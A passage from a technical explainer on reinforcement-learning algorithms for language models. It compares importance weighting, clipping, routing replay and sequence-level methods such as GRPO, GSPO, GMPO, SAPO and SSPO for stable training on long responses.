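In theory, stale samples do not change the optimum, but fresher samples still helped in these experiments. On summarisation, the win rate was 0.67 when 40% of the picks came from the newest responses, 0.82 at 50% and 0.80 at 60%. GSM8K was more sensitive to stale samples, and 95% of its picks came from responses at most three updates old. The GSM8K result is therefore good evidence for running generation and training in parallel, but weak evidence for learning from very old data. Cohen and colleagues saw no significant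 benefit from fresher samples in preliminary tests of SPO. The findings may differ because of the tasks, the learning rates or the way each method estimates $Z$.

### Long responses

The log-ratio $\ell$ and its gradient are both sums over tokens. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of about 3 over 1,000 tokens and 10 over 10,000, and squaring magnifies the difference. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *FlowRL* that gradients exploded when they applied trajectory balance to reasoning responses of up to 8,000 tokens.

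They made three changes. They divided the log-ratio by the number of tokens, multiplied the loss by a clipped importance weight for the whole response, and trained a small network to predict $\log Z$ from the prompt. They also rescaled the rewards within each group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The resulting loss, with $c$ for the inverse of $\beta$ and $\hat{r}$ for the rescaled reward, is

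$$w\,\Big(\log Z_\phi(x) + \tfrac{1}{T}\,\ell - c\,\hat{r}\Big)^2, \qquad c = 15$$

FlowRL scored higher on average than the standard methods across six mathematics benchmarks. The table also includes GFlowRL, a successor from Microsoft (Liu, Xu and colleagues, *GFlowRL*, 2026).

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
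| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| FlowRL with random $\log Z$ | 36.2 | 44.7 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 |

The gains were uneven, and on AMC 2023, one of the six benchmarks, the 7B model scored ten points lower with FlowRL than with GRPO. Removing the importance weight reduced FlowRL's 7B average from 35.6 to 26.7. This is surprising because the loss should work with samples from any source. An inaccurate $\log Z$ may be part of the reason, since it does harm only on stale samples. But clipping keeps the weight close to 1, so the inaccuracy probably does not explain the full nine-point drop.

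Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to matching the whole reward distribution instead of maximising reward. The sizes of the terms in the loss make this doubtful. If half the answers in a group are right, $c\,\hat{r}$ is +15 for the right answers and −15 for the wrong ones. The loss compares this with the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, divided by response length. For a 1,000-token response that has become $e^{20}$ times as likely as under the reference policy, that term is only 20/1,000 = 0.02. The reference policy therefore has almost no influence, and the update is close to REINFORCE with rescaled rewards and no penalty.

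This also helps explain the random-$\log Z$ result in the table. Liu, Xu and colleagues replaced the learned value with noise (mean 0.5, standard deviation 1), which is small compared with 15. They conclude that the learned network contributes almost nothing. That fits the 7B result, but at 32B the noise lowered the score by 3.7 points.

GFlowRL replaces the network with a group estimate and limits how large the error for a response can be. This made training much more stable. In one FlowRL run, the gradient norm exceeded a million on 55 of 421 steps, while GFlowRL's never exceeded 6.2. FlowRL diverged on two mixture-of-experts models, but GFlowRL trained both. It scored 78.3 on the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 75.8 for GRPO, and 83.4 on the 235-billion-parameter model, compared with 82.4 for GRPO. On the larger model, GFlowRL took 30 steps and GRPO took 100.

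It is unclear how much of this comes from the group estimate. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the variance loss, which TBA also uses, barely improved on the untrained 7B model, scoring 25.3 compared with 23.0. Yet on fresh samples this loss gives the same gradient as using a group-mean baseline. The other changes must therefore matter a great deal, and removing only the limit on errors lowered the score by 3.9 points. GFlowRL's accuracy also changed by only one point as $c$ varied from 1 to 10, as we would expect if the reference term has little influence.

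Dividing by length also changes the target. When the errors are zero, the policy satisfies $\pi = \pi_0\,e^{T(c\,r - k)}$, where $k$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. If all responses have the same length $T$, this is the usual target with $\beta$ divided by $T$. At 1,000 tokens and $c = 15$, the effective $\beta$ is 1/15,000, so the target is essentially the reference policy with all but the highest-scoring answers removed. If lengths differ, the target also favours longer correct answers. If a correct 1,000-token answer becomes three times as likely as under the reference policy, an equally correct 2,000-token answer becomes nine times as likely. The exponent depends on the number of extra tokens, so even a modest percentage difference in length can matter in a long response, though Liu, Xu and colleagues call the distortion mild because lengths vary only modestly within a group.

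SPO and TBA keep the full sum and therefore the original target. SPO's longest outputs were contest programs, and TBA's were GSM8K answers of at most 512 tokens. Neither experiment shows that a loss that uses the full sum would be stable on reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens or more.

### A fixed reference policy

The equation also limits what a policy can learn from other sources. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the target makes every correct solution about 100 times as likely, whatever its source. A human solution with probability $10^{-50}$ under the reference policy therefore has a target probability of about $10^{-48}$, so the optimal policy still almost never writes it. Offline data can speed up learning and may help on related problems, as it seems to have done for SPO, but in practice it does not add new solutions to the target.

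Cohen and colleagues name the fixed reference policy as a limitation and expect that updating it would improve both pass@1 and pass@10. Updating it would require new estimates of $Q_0$ during training, since the 800 samples per prompt come from the original reference policy. It would also weaken the constraint. If the policy reaches its target, becomes the new reference and then reaches the new target at the same $\beta$, the result is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$, the same as training once with $\beta$ halved.

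## Why do token-level updates work when the reward is for the whole response?

In theory, the regression losses in the previous section can use responses from any source without importance weights. Policy gradients need these weights once the policy has changed since the responses were generated, and the exact weight for a response is the product of its token ratios. PPO and GRPO, the most widely used algorithms, instead weight each token by its own ratio, even though the reward is for the whole response. This works because token-level and response-level weights give identical updates on samples from the current policy, and similar updates while the policy remains close to the model that generated the responses.

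### Where off-policy samples come from

Ordinary policy gradient methods use each sample for one update. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to make several updates from each batch, but found that repeated steps on the ordinary loss often damaged the policy.

With language models, slow generation is another reason to reuse responses, because extra machines can generate more responses at once but cannot finish a long one sooner. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the standard practice of generating one large batch, splitting it into mini-batches and updating the policy on each. If a batch has 8,192 responses and each update uses 1,024, the policy has changed seven times before training reaches the last mini-batch. Asynchronous systems can also update the weights partway through a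 response, so that different versions of the model write different parts of it.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) traces training–inference mismatch to floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can make $(a+b)+c$ differ from $a+(b+c)$. The generating and training software add numbers in different orders, and the generating software may also change its order when the number of simultaneous requests changes. The effect on most tokens is tiny, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports probability differences of up to 1.0 for a few tokens, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

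### Why the exact weight is unusable

The exact weight $W = \prod_t \rho_t$ has the right average, but its variance is a problem. Given the text so far, each $\rho_t$ averages $\sum \mu \cdot \pi_\theta/\mu = \sum \pi_\theta = 1$ under the behaviour policy, so $W$ also averages 1.

Suppose that the log-ratios of the tokens are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.02, so that a typical token has become about 2% more or less likely. If the mean weight is 1, then $\mathbb{E}[W^2] = e^{T\sigma^2}$. The usual measure of how many samples a weighted average is really worth is the effective sample size. As a share of the samples, it is

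$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[W])^2}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]} = e^{-T\sigma^2}$$

| Tokens per response | Usable share of samples | Share of responses that carry half the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 32,768 | 0.0002% | 0.01% |

When responses are 10,000 tokens long and each is weighted by its whole-response ratio, a batch of 1,024 stale responses is about as useful as 19 fresh ones. With single-token ratios, the usable share of the batch is 99.96% at any response length.

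### PPO and GRPO

PPO uses these single-token ratios and limits how far each can move. With $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the model at the time of sampling, as computed by the training software, and $\rho_t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. When the minimum selects this constant, the token's gradient disappears. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there are six cases:

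| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient kept | Gradient kept | Gradient removed |
| Negative advantage | Gradient removed | Gradient kept | Gradient kept |

If a token has an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5, the minimum of 1.5 and 1.2 is the constant 1.2, so the token's own term stops making it more likely. If the ratio is 0.5, the minimum of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.5, so the term can still make the token more likely. With an advantage of −1, the term stops making the token less likely at a ratio of 0.5 but can still do so at 1.5. Clipping removes only the updates that would push a ratio further outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. It doesn't pull the ratio back, and updates for other tokens can still move it.

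A token with a negative advantage and a very large ratio keeps its full gradient. In ordinary reinforcement learning this is sensible, because the policy has made a bad action more likely and should correct the mistake. But *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) points out that the large ratio may be a numerical error. If the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, and an algorithm that uses it multiplies the gradient by 900.

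Schulman and colleagues also tested a soft constraint, replacing clipping with a penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. An adaptive version doubled $\lambda$ when the divergence rose too far above a chosen value and halved it when the divergence fell too far below. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, so clipping's small advantage is weak evidence about language models.

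GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipping but drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, notes that the critic is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO samples $G$ responses per prompt and gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

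If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Token $t$ of response $i$ then contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,k_{3,i,t}$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each response, then over the $G$ responses, and maximises the expected result. This objective contains both constraints, since clipping limits the move away from the sampling model while the $k_3$ term ties the policy to the reference.

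In the original experiment, GRPO used 64 responses per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The run made only one update per batch, so every ratio in the objective was 1 and clipping had no effect. The result is therefore no evidence that token-level weights work on stale data.

### The first-order approximation

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team justify token-level weights by deriving them from the whole-response objective. Write each ratio as $\rho_t = 1 + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small. The exact weight is then

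$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{s<t} \delta_s \delta_t + \dots \;\approx\; 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

The approximation drops all products of two or more $\delta$s. Substituting it into the objective $\mathbb{E}_\mu[W A]$ and differentiating, with $\nabla_\theta \delta_t = \nabla_\theta \rho_t = \rho_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t})$, gives

$$\nabla_\theta J \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

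The token-level update is REINFORCE with a separate weight for each token. The exact gradient has $W$ in place of every $\rho_t$. So the token-level update optimises for the reward for the whole response, without requiring an estimate of how much each token contributed to it.

The approximation depends on the total change over the response being small, and small changes per token do not guarantee that. If every ratio is 1.001, then $W$ is 1.105 after 100 tokens, and the approximation gives 1.1. After 1,000 tokens the values are 2.72 and 2, and after 10,000 they are about 22,000 and 11. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1, so much of the change cancels, but the variance table above shows how much can remain.

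Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact formula for the error:

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[r \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[r \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big(1 - \prod_{j>t} \rho_j\Big)\Big]$$

The first term is the improvement that the token-level objective predicts. It adds up the effects of changing one token at a time while the behaviour policy generates all the others. The second term corrects for interactions between these changes. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the token-level approximation as setting the product of the later tokens' ratios to one.

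Suppose a response has two tokens, each right with probability 0.5 under the behaviour policy and 0.6 under the new one. If the reward requires both tokens to be right, the success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11. If one right token is enough, it rises from 0.75 to 0.84, a gain of 0.09. The token-level objective predicts a gain of 0.10 in both cases. If the new probability is 0.9 instead, the true gains are 0.56 and 0.24, and the objective predicts 0.40 for both. It still correctly predicts an improvement, but it misses the now large difference between a task where the token changes reinforce each other and one where they overlap.

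A token's ratio also does not correct for how likely the policy was to reach the preceding text (*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The mathematical guarantees for token-level updates stop being useful at the response lengths used in practice. The standard bound on the error grows with the square of the response length. For 4,096 tokens and a maximum divergence of 0.0001 per token, Li and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,677, although no reward can exceed 1. With further assumptions they reduce it to 4.1, but guaranteeing improvement would still require a predicted gain above 4.1, and the real gain cannot exceed 1. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the gradient error for one response by a multiple of $e^D - 1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute log-ratios. In the 2% example, $e^D - 1$ is about 0.17 after 10 tokens and 9 million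 after 1,000. These worst-case bounds cannot prove that token-level updates are safe for long responses, and only experiments can show how large the error usually is.

### Routing replay

Small ratios are harder to maintain in mixture-of-experts models. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts, sends the token to the $k$ with the highest scores and mixes their outputs. When two experts nearly tie for the $k$th place, a rounding error can change which one the router selects, and the layer's output then changes sharply instead of slightly.

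In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with the inference software, then ran the same text through the training software. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for an 8-billion-parameter dense model, which has no routers. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues found that each update also changed about 10% of the experts active for a given response.

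Routing replay records the selected experts and reuses them in training. There are two versions, which differ in whose selection they record. Vanilla routing replay (R2) uses the selection that the training software makes with the old weights, so it removes routing changes due to staleness. Rollout routing replay (R3), introduced by Ma and colleagues, uses the selection made during generation, so it removes those due to mismatch as well. If $I_i$ is 1 for the recorded experts and 0 for the rest, and $z_i$ is the router's current score, R3 gives expert $i$ the mixing weight

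$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{z_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{z_j}}$$

The router still learns, because its current scores determine the weights. In the same test, R3 reduced the divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's, and made large discrepancies a tenth as common. It slowed training by 3.45%. To record the routing, the production training framework described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) stores a 32-bit integer for each selected expert in each layer for almost every token. For a 32,768-token response from a model with 48 layers and 8 experts per token, this takes about 50 megabytes.

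Replay makes the approximation more accurate by changing the policy it applies to. Suppose that a router now scores experts P, Q and R at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 and selects two. Without replay, it would mix P and Q with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the recorded routing lists P and R, replay mixes those with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. R then receives a gradient although the current model would not use it, and Q receives none. *PR2* (2026) raises the same concern about experts that would become active after router updates. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting gradient bias by comparing replayed routing with ordinary routing. The deployed model uses its own routing, so training has optimised a slightly different policy from the one people use.

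R2 does not have this bias in the first mini-batch, because the weights have not yet changed and the recorded experts are the current ones. R3 has some bias from the start. Developers value the stability that replay provides. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for stable reinforcement learning.

### Tests on a 30-billion-parameter model

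Zheng and colleagues tested their theory with MiniRL, a deliberately simple algorithm. Its gradient is the first-order formula above with a mask $M_t$ added:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_t\, \rho_t\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}$$

The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation or the length. The mask is 0 where PPO's clipping would remove the gradient and 1 elsewhere. The mask depends on $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, so clipping limits only staleness, while the weight corrects for both staleness and mismatch. The allowed range for this ratio was 0.8 to 1.27, and the weight was capped at 5.

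The experiments used a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B fine-tuned on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The test set was 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Generation used 8-bit numbers and training used 16-bit numbers, a deliberately large mismatch. Each update used 1,024 responses (16 for each of 64 prompts) and took five to six GPU hours. The whole study took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

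In the first set of runs, every batch got a single update, so mismatch was the only source of off-policy data:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| MiniRL | Best score and most stable |
| Loss divided by response length | Stable, but lower score |
| No correction for mismatch | Rapid collapse and a sharp drop in entropy |
| MiniRL with R3 | Smaller mismatch, but no gain in score |
| R3 without the correction | Rapid collapse |

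The lower score with length normalisation fits the theory, since dividing by length changes how much each response counts and the result no longer approximates the true objective. Zheng and colleagues interpret the collapse without the correction in the same way, but the mathematics supports this less clearly. Because $\log \rho_t \approx \delta_t$, an objective with $\sum_t \log \rho_t$ in place of $\sum_t \delta_t$ is equally accurate to first order, and its gradient has no weights. The approximation alone therefore does not explain why only one version collapsed. A likely reason is that the ratio limits the damage from wrong answers. As the training software's probability for a token falls towards zero, so does the token's weight, whereas an unweighted update has no such reduction.

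The second set of runs split each batch into two, four or eight updates. With two or four, training collapsed early if either clipping or replay was removed. R2 did better than R3 with two updates per batch, but R3 did better with four and eight, where R2 could not keep training stable. This matches the trade-off described above, in which R3's more accurate approximation is worth its bias when samples are stale but not when they are nearly fresh.

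Stable runs reached similar peak scores whether or not they reused data. The researchers also fine-tuned three copies of a smaller mixture-of-experts model, each on responses from a different advanced model, and then trained each copy with MiniRL and R2. All three ended at about the same level. Zheng and colleagues conclude that stability matters more than the starting point, though they showed this only for competition mathematics.

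Ma and colleagues reported benefits from R3 even with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier study used shorter runs, of at most 180 steps, and 16-bit generation.

### Does clipping limit the right thing?

Qi and colleagues found that MiniRL can collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. MiniRL's training–inference mismatch grew until performance collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the use of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the clipping rule. If the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training software gives it 0.65 with the same weights, MiniRL's clipping starts from a ratio of 1, although the token's probability is already 30% higher than when it was sampled. To test this explanation,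 they changed only one thing in a stable algorithm of their own, measuring the policy's movement from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ instead of $\mu$, and it also collapsed.

They traced the instability to a small group of updates. Starting from an algorithm with token weights and no clipping, they blocked only updates from poor responses in which a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 from its value under $\mu$. This stabilised training, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Capping the weights, as some training frameworks do, made training collapse sooner.

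The ratio may also be the wrong quantity to limit. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows the update, although 19% has moved. Qi and colleagues therefore limit the change in the distribution instead of the ratio. With this rule, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained stably without routing replay, though replay improved it further. MiniRL may thus need replay partly because it clips based on the ratio.

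Other results suggest that token-level corrections are fragile. Li and colleagues found that PPO's clipping made training less stable on an 8-billion-parameter dense model. *Beyond Precision* reports experiments in which capping or masking the importance weights sometimes only postponed the collapse. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues go further and call GRPO's token-level objective ill-posed, because each ratio comes from a single sampled token.

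## How do sequence-level methods keep their weights within bounds?

The exact weight for a long response is too noisy to use, and single-token weights are an approximation that gets worse as the policy moves away from the behaviour policy. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 are alternatives. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives every token in a response the same weight and drops whole responses whose probability has changed too much. Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization (GMPO) also uses one weight per response but drops individual tokens. Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO) replaces the cut-off with a smooth gate on each token, and Soft Sequence Policy Optimization (SSPO) combines such gates into one weight for the response. All four limit only the distance from the behaviour policy, so staying near the reference policy requires a separate KL penalty, which the formulas below omit.

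### GSPO: one weight and one cut-off per response

GSPO weights response $i$ by $s_i = W_i^{1/T_i}$, the geometric mean of its token ratios. With $G$ responses to a prompt and the same advantages as GRPO, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(s_i, 1-\epsilon_1, 1+\epsilon_2)\,A_i\big)\bigg]$$

This is PPO's clipping rule applied to a whole response. When $s_i$ passes the limit in the direction that the advantage favours, every token in the response loses its gradient. Otherwise the response contributes

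$$\frac{s_i A_i}{G\,T_i}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

Every token in a response thus gets the same weight $s_i$, whereas GRPO gives each token its own ratio $\rho_{i,t}$. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues attribute GRPO's instability to these unequal weights, which can fall to 0 in good responses and grow without limit in bad ones.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" argues that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. The reward is for the whole response, so the correction for stale samples should be too. The paper also objects that each GRPO ratio comes from a single sampled token, but this would count against whole-response weights as well, since a training run rarely draws the same long response twice. One sample per distribution is enough for an importance weight to have the right average, and the noise averages out over the batch. A stronger objection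 to token weights, covered in the previous section, is that they ignore how likely the policy was to reach the preceding text. GSPO does not fix that, because $s_i$ is the $T_i$-th root of the response's importance weight rather than the weight itself.

The root keeps $s_i$ very close to 1, so the clip range has to be tiny. Zheng and colleagues allowed $s_i$ to fall by 0.0003 or rise by 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. These limits are less strict than they look, because the probability of the whole response changes by $s_i^{T_i}$:

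| Tokens in the response | Change in the response's probability at the two limits |
|---|---|
| 100 | × 0.97 and × 1.04 |
| 1,000 | × 0.74 and × 1.49 |
| 10,000 | × 0.05 and × 55 |

Zheng and colleagues note that without the root, responses of different lengths would need different clip ranges. With the root, the same range on $s_i$ applies to all responses, but the probability of a long response may change far more than that of a short one before GSPO clips it.

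GSPO clipped about a hundred times more tokens than GRPO in their experiment, and adjusting the ranges did not change that order of magnitude. The earlier example of independent token log-ratios with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a feel for this. GRPO would clip essentially nothing. With 1,000-token responses, GSPO would clip about 17% of those with positive advantage and 44% of those with negative advantage. (The shares differ mainly because the average log-ratio on samples from the old model is slightly below zero, so $s_i$ tends to drift down.)

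Even so, GSPO reached higher rewards than GRPO for the same compute and the same number of prompts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and make poor use of samples. GSPO's advantage could equally come from restraining the policy more, since GRPO's limits almost never take effect.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" reports that GSPO trained a mixture-of-experts model stably without routing replay. A change of experts can alter individual token probabilities a lot, but it alters the average log-ratio over the response much less. For the same reason, the paper predicts that GSPO could use the probabilities from the generating software directly instead of recomputing them in the training software. The clip range may be too narrow for this. Ma and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.0015 between the generating and training software on a mixture-of-experts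 model. If that is an average per token, the sequence-level ratio $s_i$ would start near 0.9985, already below the lower limit of 0.9997, and GSPO would discard most responses with negative advantage before the first update.

Zheng and colleagues offer a variant called GSPO-token for tasks with several turns, where a developer may want different advantages for different parts of a response. It keeps the value of $s_i$ as the weight but lets each token have its own advantage. When all tokens in a response have the same advantage, its gradient is the same as GSPO's.

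### GMPO: clipping inside the geometric mean

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, arrived at almost the same weight from a different complaint. They observed that a few tokens reach extreme ratios during GRPO training and that each of them then gets an outsized update. GRPO's objective is an arithmetic mean of the token ratios times the advantage. A geometric mean is less sensitive to outliers, so they maximise

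$$\mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i} c_{i,t}\Big)^{1/T_i}\bigg], \qquad c_{i,t} = \begin{cases}\min(\rho_{i,t},\, e^{0.4}) & A_i > 0\\ \max(\rho_{i,t},\, e^{-0.4}) & A_i < 0\end{cases}$$

Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization (GMPO) clips each token's probability ratio at 0.67 and 1.49, which are wider limits than the usual 0.8 and 1.2. A token beyond the limit gets no gradient, and every other token gets the geometric mean of the clipped ratios as its weight. Without the limits, GMPO is the same as GSPO without clipping. Zhao and colleagues chose these limits as a compromise, because wider limits leave more room for exploration but removing them made the ratios spread further during training.

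The previous section described a token whose ratio is 900 because of a numerical error. PPO does not clip this ratio in a bad response, and neither does GMPO. But GMPO uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which in a 1,000-token response is only $900^{1/1000} \approx 1.007$ if the other ratios are 1, so the error does little harm.

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for clipping individual tokens rather than whole responses. Clipping a response throws away all its tokens, including informative ones. When they tried sequence-level clipping, the token ratios also spread over a wider range during training than with token-level clipping. They describe sequence-level clipping as limiting the product $W$. If they used the same limits of $e^{\pm 0.4}$ on that product, the range is close to GSPO's for a response of 1,000 tokens, so the comparison is fair at about that length.

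A third argument, based on the range of the objective, is weaker. The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so GMPO's unclipped objective takes a narrower range of values than GRPO's, which Zhao and colleagues treat as evidence of lower variance. But halving any objective also narrows its range, and stabilises training no more than halving the learning rate would.

*One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) generalises the fixed averages used by GRPO and GMPO to a power mean, $\big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \rho_t^{\,p}\big)^{1/p}$, which is the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$ and approaches the geometric mean as $p$ goes to 0. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that GMPO's shared weight limits how strongly the model can reinforce a single pivotal token. However, a ratio above 1 shows only that a token has become more likely since sampling,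 not that it is pivotal, and on fresh samples both GRPO and GMPO weight every token in a response equally.

### SAPO: a gate on each token

Both kinds of clipping are abrupt. A response at $s_i = 1.00039$ counts in full under GSPO and one at 1.00041 not at all. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, also from Alibaba's Qwen team, replace the cut-off with a smooth function of each token's ratio:

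$$\mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{A}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\rho_t)\bigg], \qquad f(\rho) = \frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(\rho - 1)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the gate closes. Differentiating gives each token's log-probability gradient the weight

$$\rho\, f'(\rho) = \rho\;\mathrm{sech}^2\Big(\frac{\tau}{2}(\rho - 1)\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{sech}^2(z) = 4/(e^z + e^{-z})^2$ is a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 1 at zero. On fresh samples the weight is therefore 1 at any temperature. The gate closes in both directions whatever the sign of the advantage, so the token with a ratio of 900 gets practically no weight. A few outliers also no longer cost the response its other tokens, which is Gao and colleagues' main objection to GSPO.

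"Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization" uses a slightly higher temperature for negative advantages (1.05) than for positive ones (1.0), so that the gate reduces a token's weight faster in bad responses as its probability ratio moves away from 1. It treats them differently because lowering the probability of a sampled token raises the scores of all the others, most of which are irrelevant in a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the paper's test, training was most stable with a negative temperature of 1.05 and least stable with 0.95. This is surprising because the two settings produce similar gates. At a ratio of 1.5, the gate is 0.934 with a temperature of 1.05 and 0.946 with 0.95. Larger gaps appear only at extreme ratios, so either rare outliers cause the instability or ordinary variation between runs explains part of the result.

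Although SAPO works token by token, Gao and colleagues show that it approximates a sequence-level method under two conditions:

- Token ratios are close to 1, so that $\log\rho \approx \rho - 1$ and the factor $\rho$ in the weight can be ignored.
- Log-ratios vary little within a response. Let $v$ be their variance around the mean, $\log s_i$.

*Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* expands each token's gate around $\log s_i$, the mean log-ratio of the tokens in response $i$. The first-order terms cancel when the gates are averaged over the response, and the remainder is at most $\tau^2 v/4$, where $\tau$ is the gate's temperature and $v$ is the variance of the token log-ratios. When $v$ is small, the average gate is therefore close to a single gate for the whole response, $\mathrm{sech}^2(\frac{\tau}{2}\log s_i)$.

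The conditions were checked on more than 100,000 responses and a billion tokens from stale mini-batches, using a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a 4-billion-parameter dense model. The ratios clustered tightly around 1, and the variance $v$ was typically below 0.02, with a wider spread for the mixture-of-experts model. At $\tau = 1$, a variance of 0.02 limits the error to 0.005.

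The approximation holds for most responses, but SAPO resembles GSPO only in form. At $\tau = 1$, the response-level gate falls to one half only when $s_i$ reaches 5.8, whereas GSPO cuts off at 1.0004. Over the range of $s_i$ that GSPO leaves unclipped, SAPO's gate is indistinguishable from 1. A variance of 0.02 also means that a typical token ratio differs from the response's mean by about 14%. The factor $\rho$, which the derivation drops, therefore varies much more than the gate, and SAPO's weights in this range are close to unclipped GRPO weights.

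### SSPO: gates inside the geometric mean

Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that SAPO's two conditions may fail for long responses or early in training. They want a weight that belongs to the whole response by construction and still treats outlying tokens separately, so they put smooth gates where GMPO has clipped ratios:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i} f(\rho_{i,t})\Big)^{1/T_i}\bigg], \qquad f(\rho) = \exp\Big(\tau \arctan\frac{\log\rho}{\tau}\Big)$$

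The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. A token's share of the gradient is therefore the slope of $\log f$ with respect to $\log\rho$, which for this gate is
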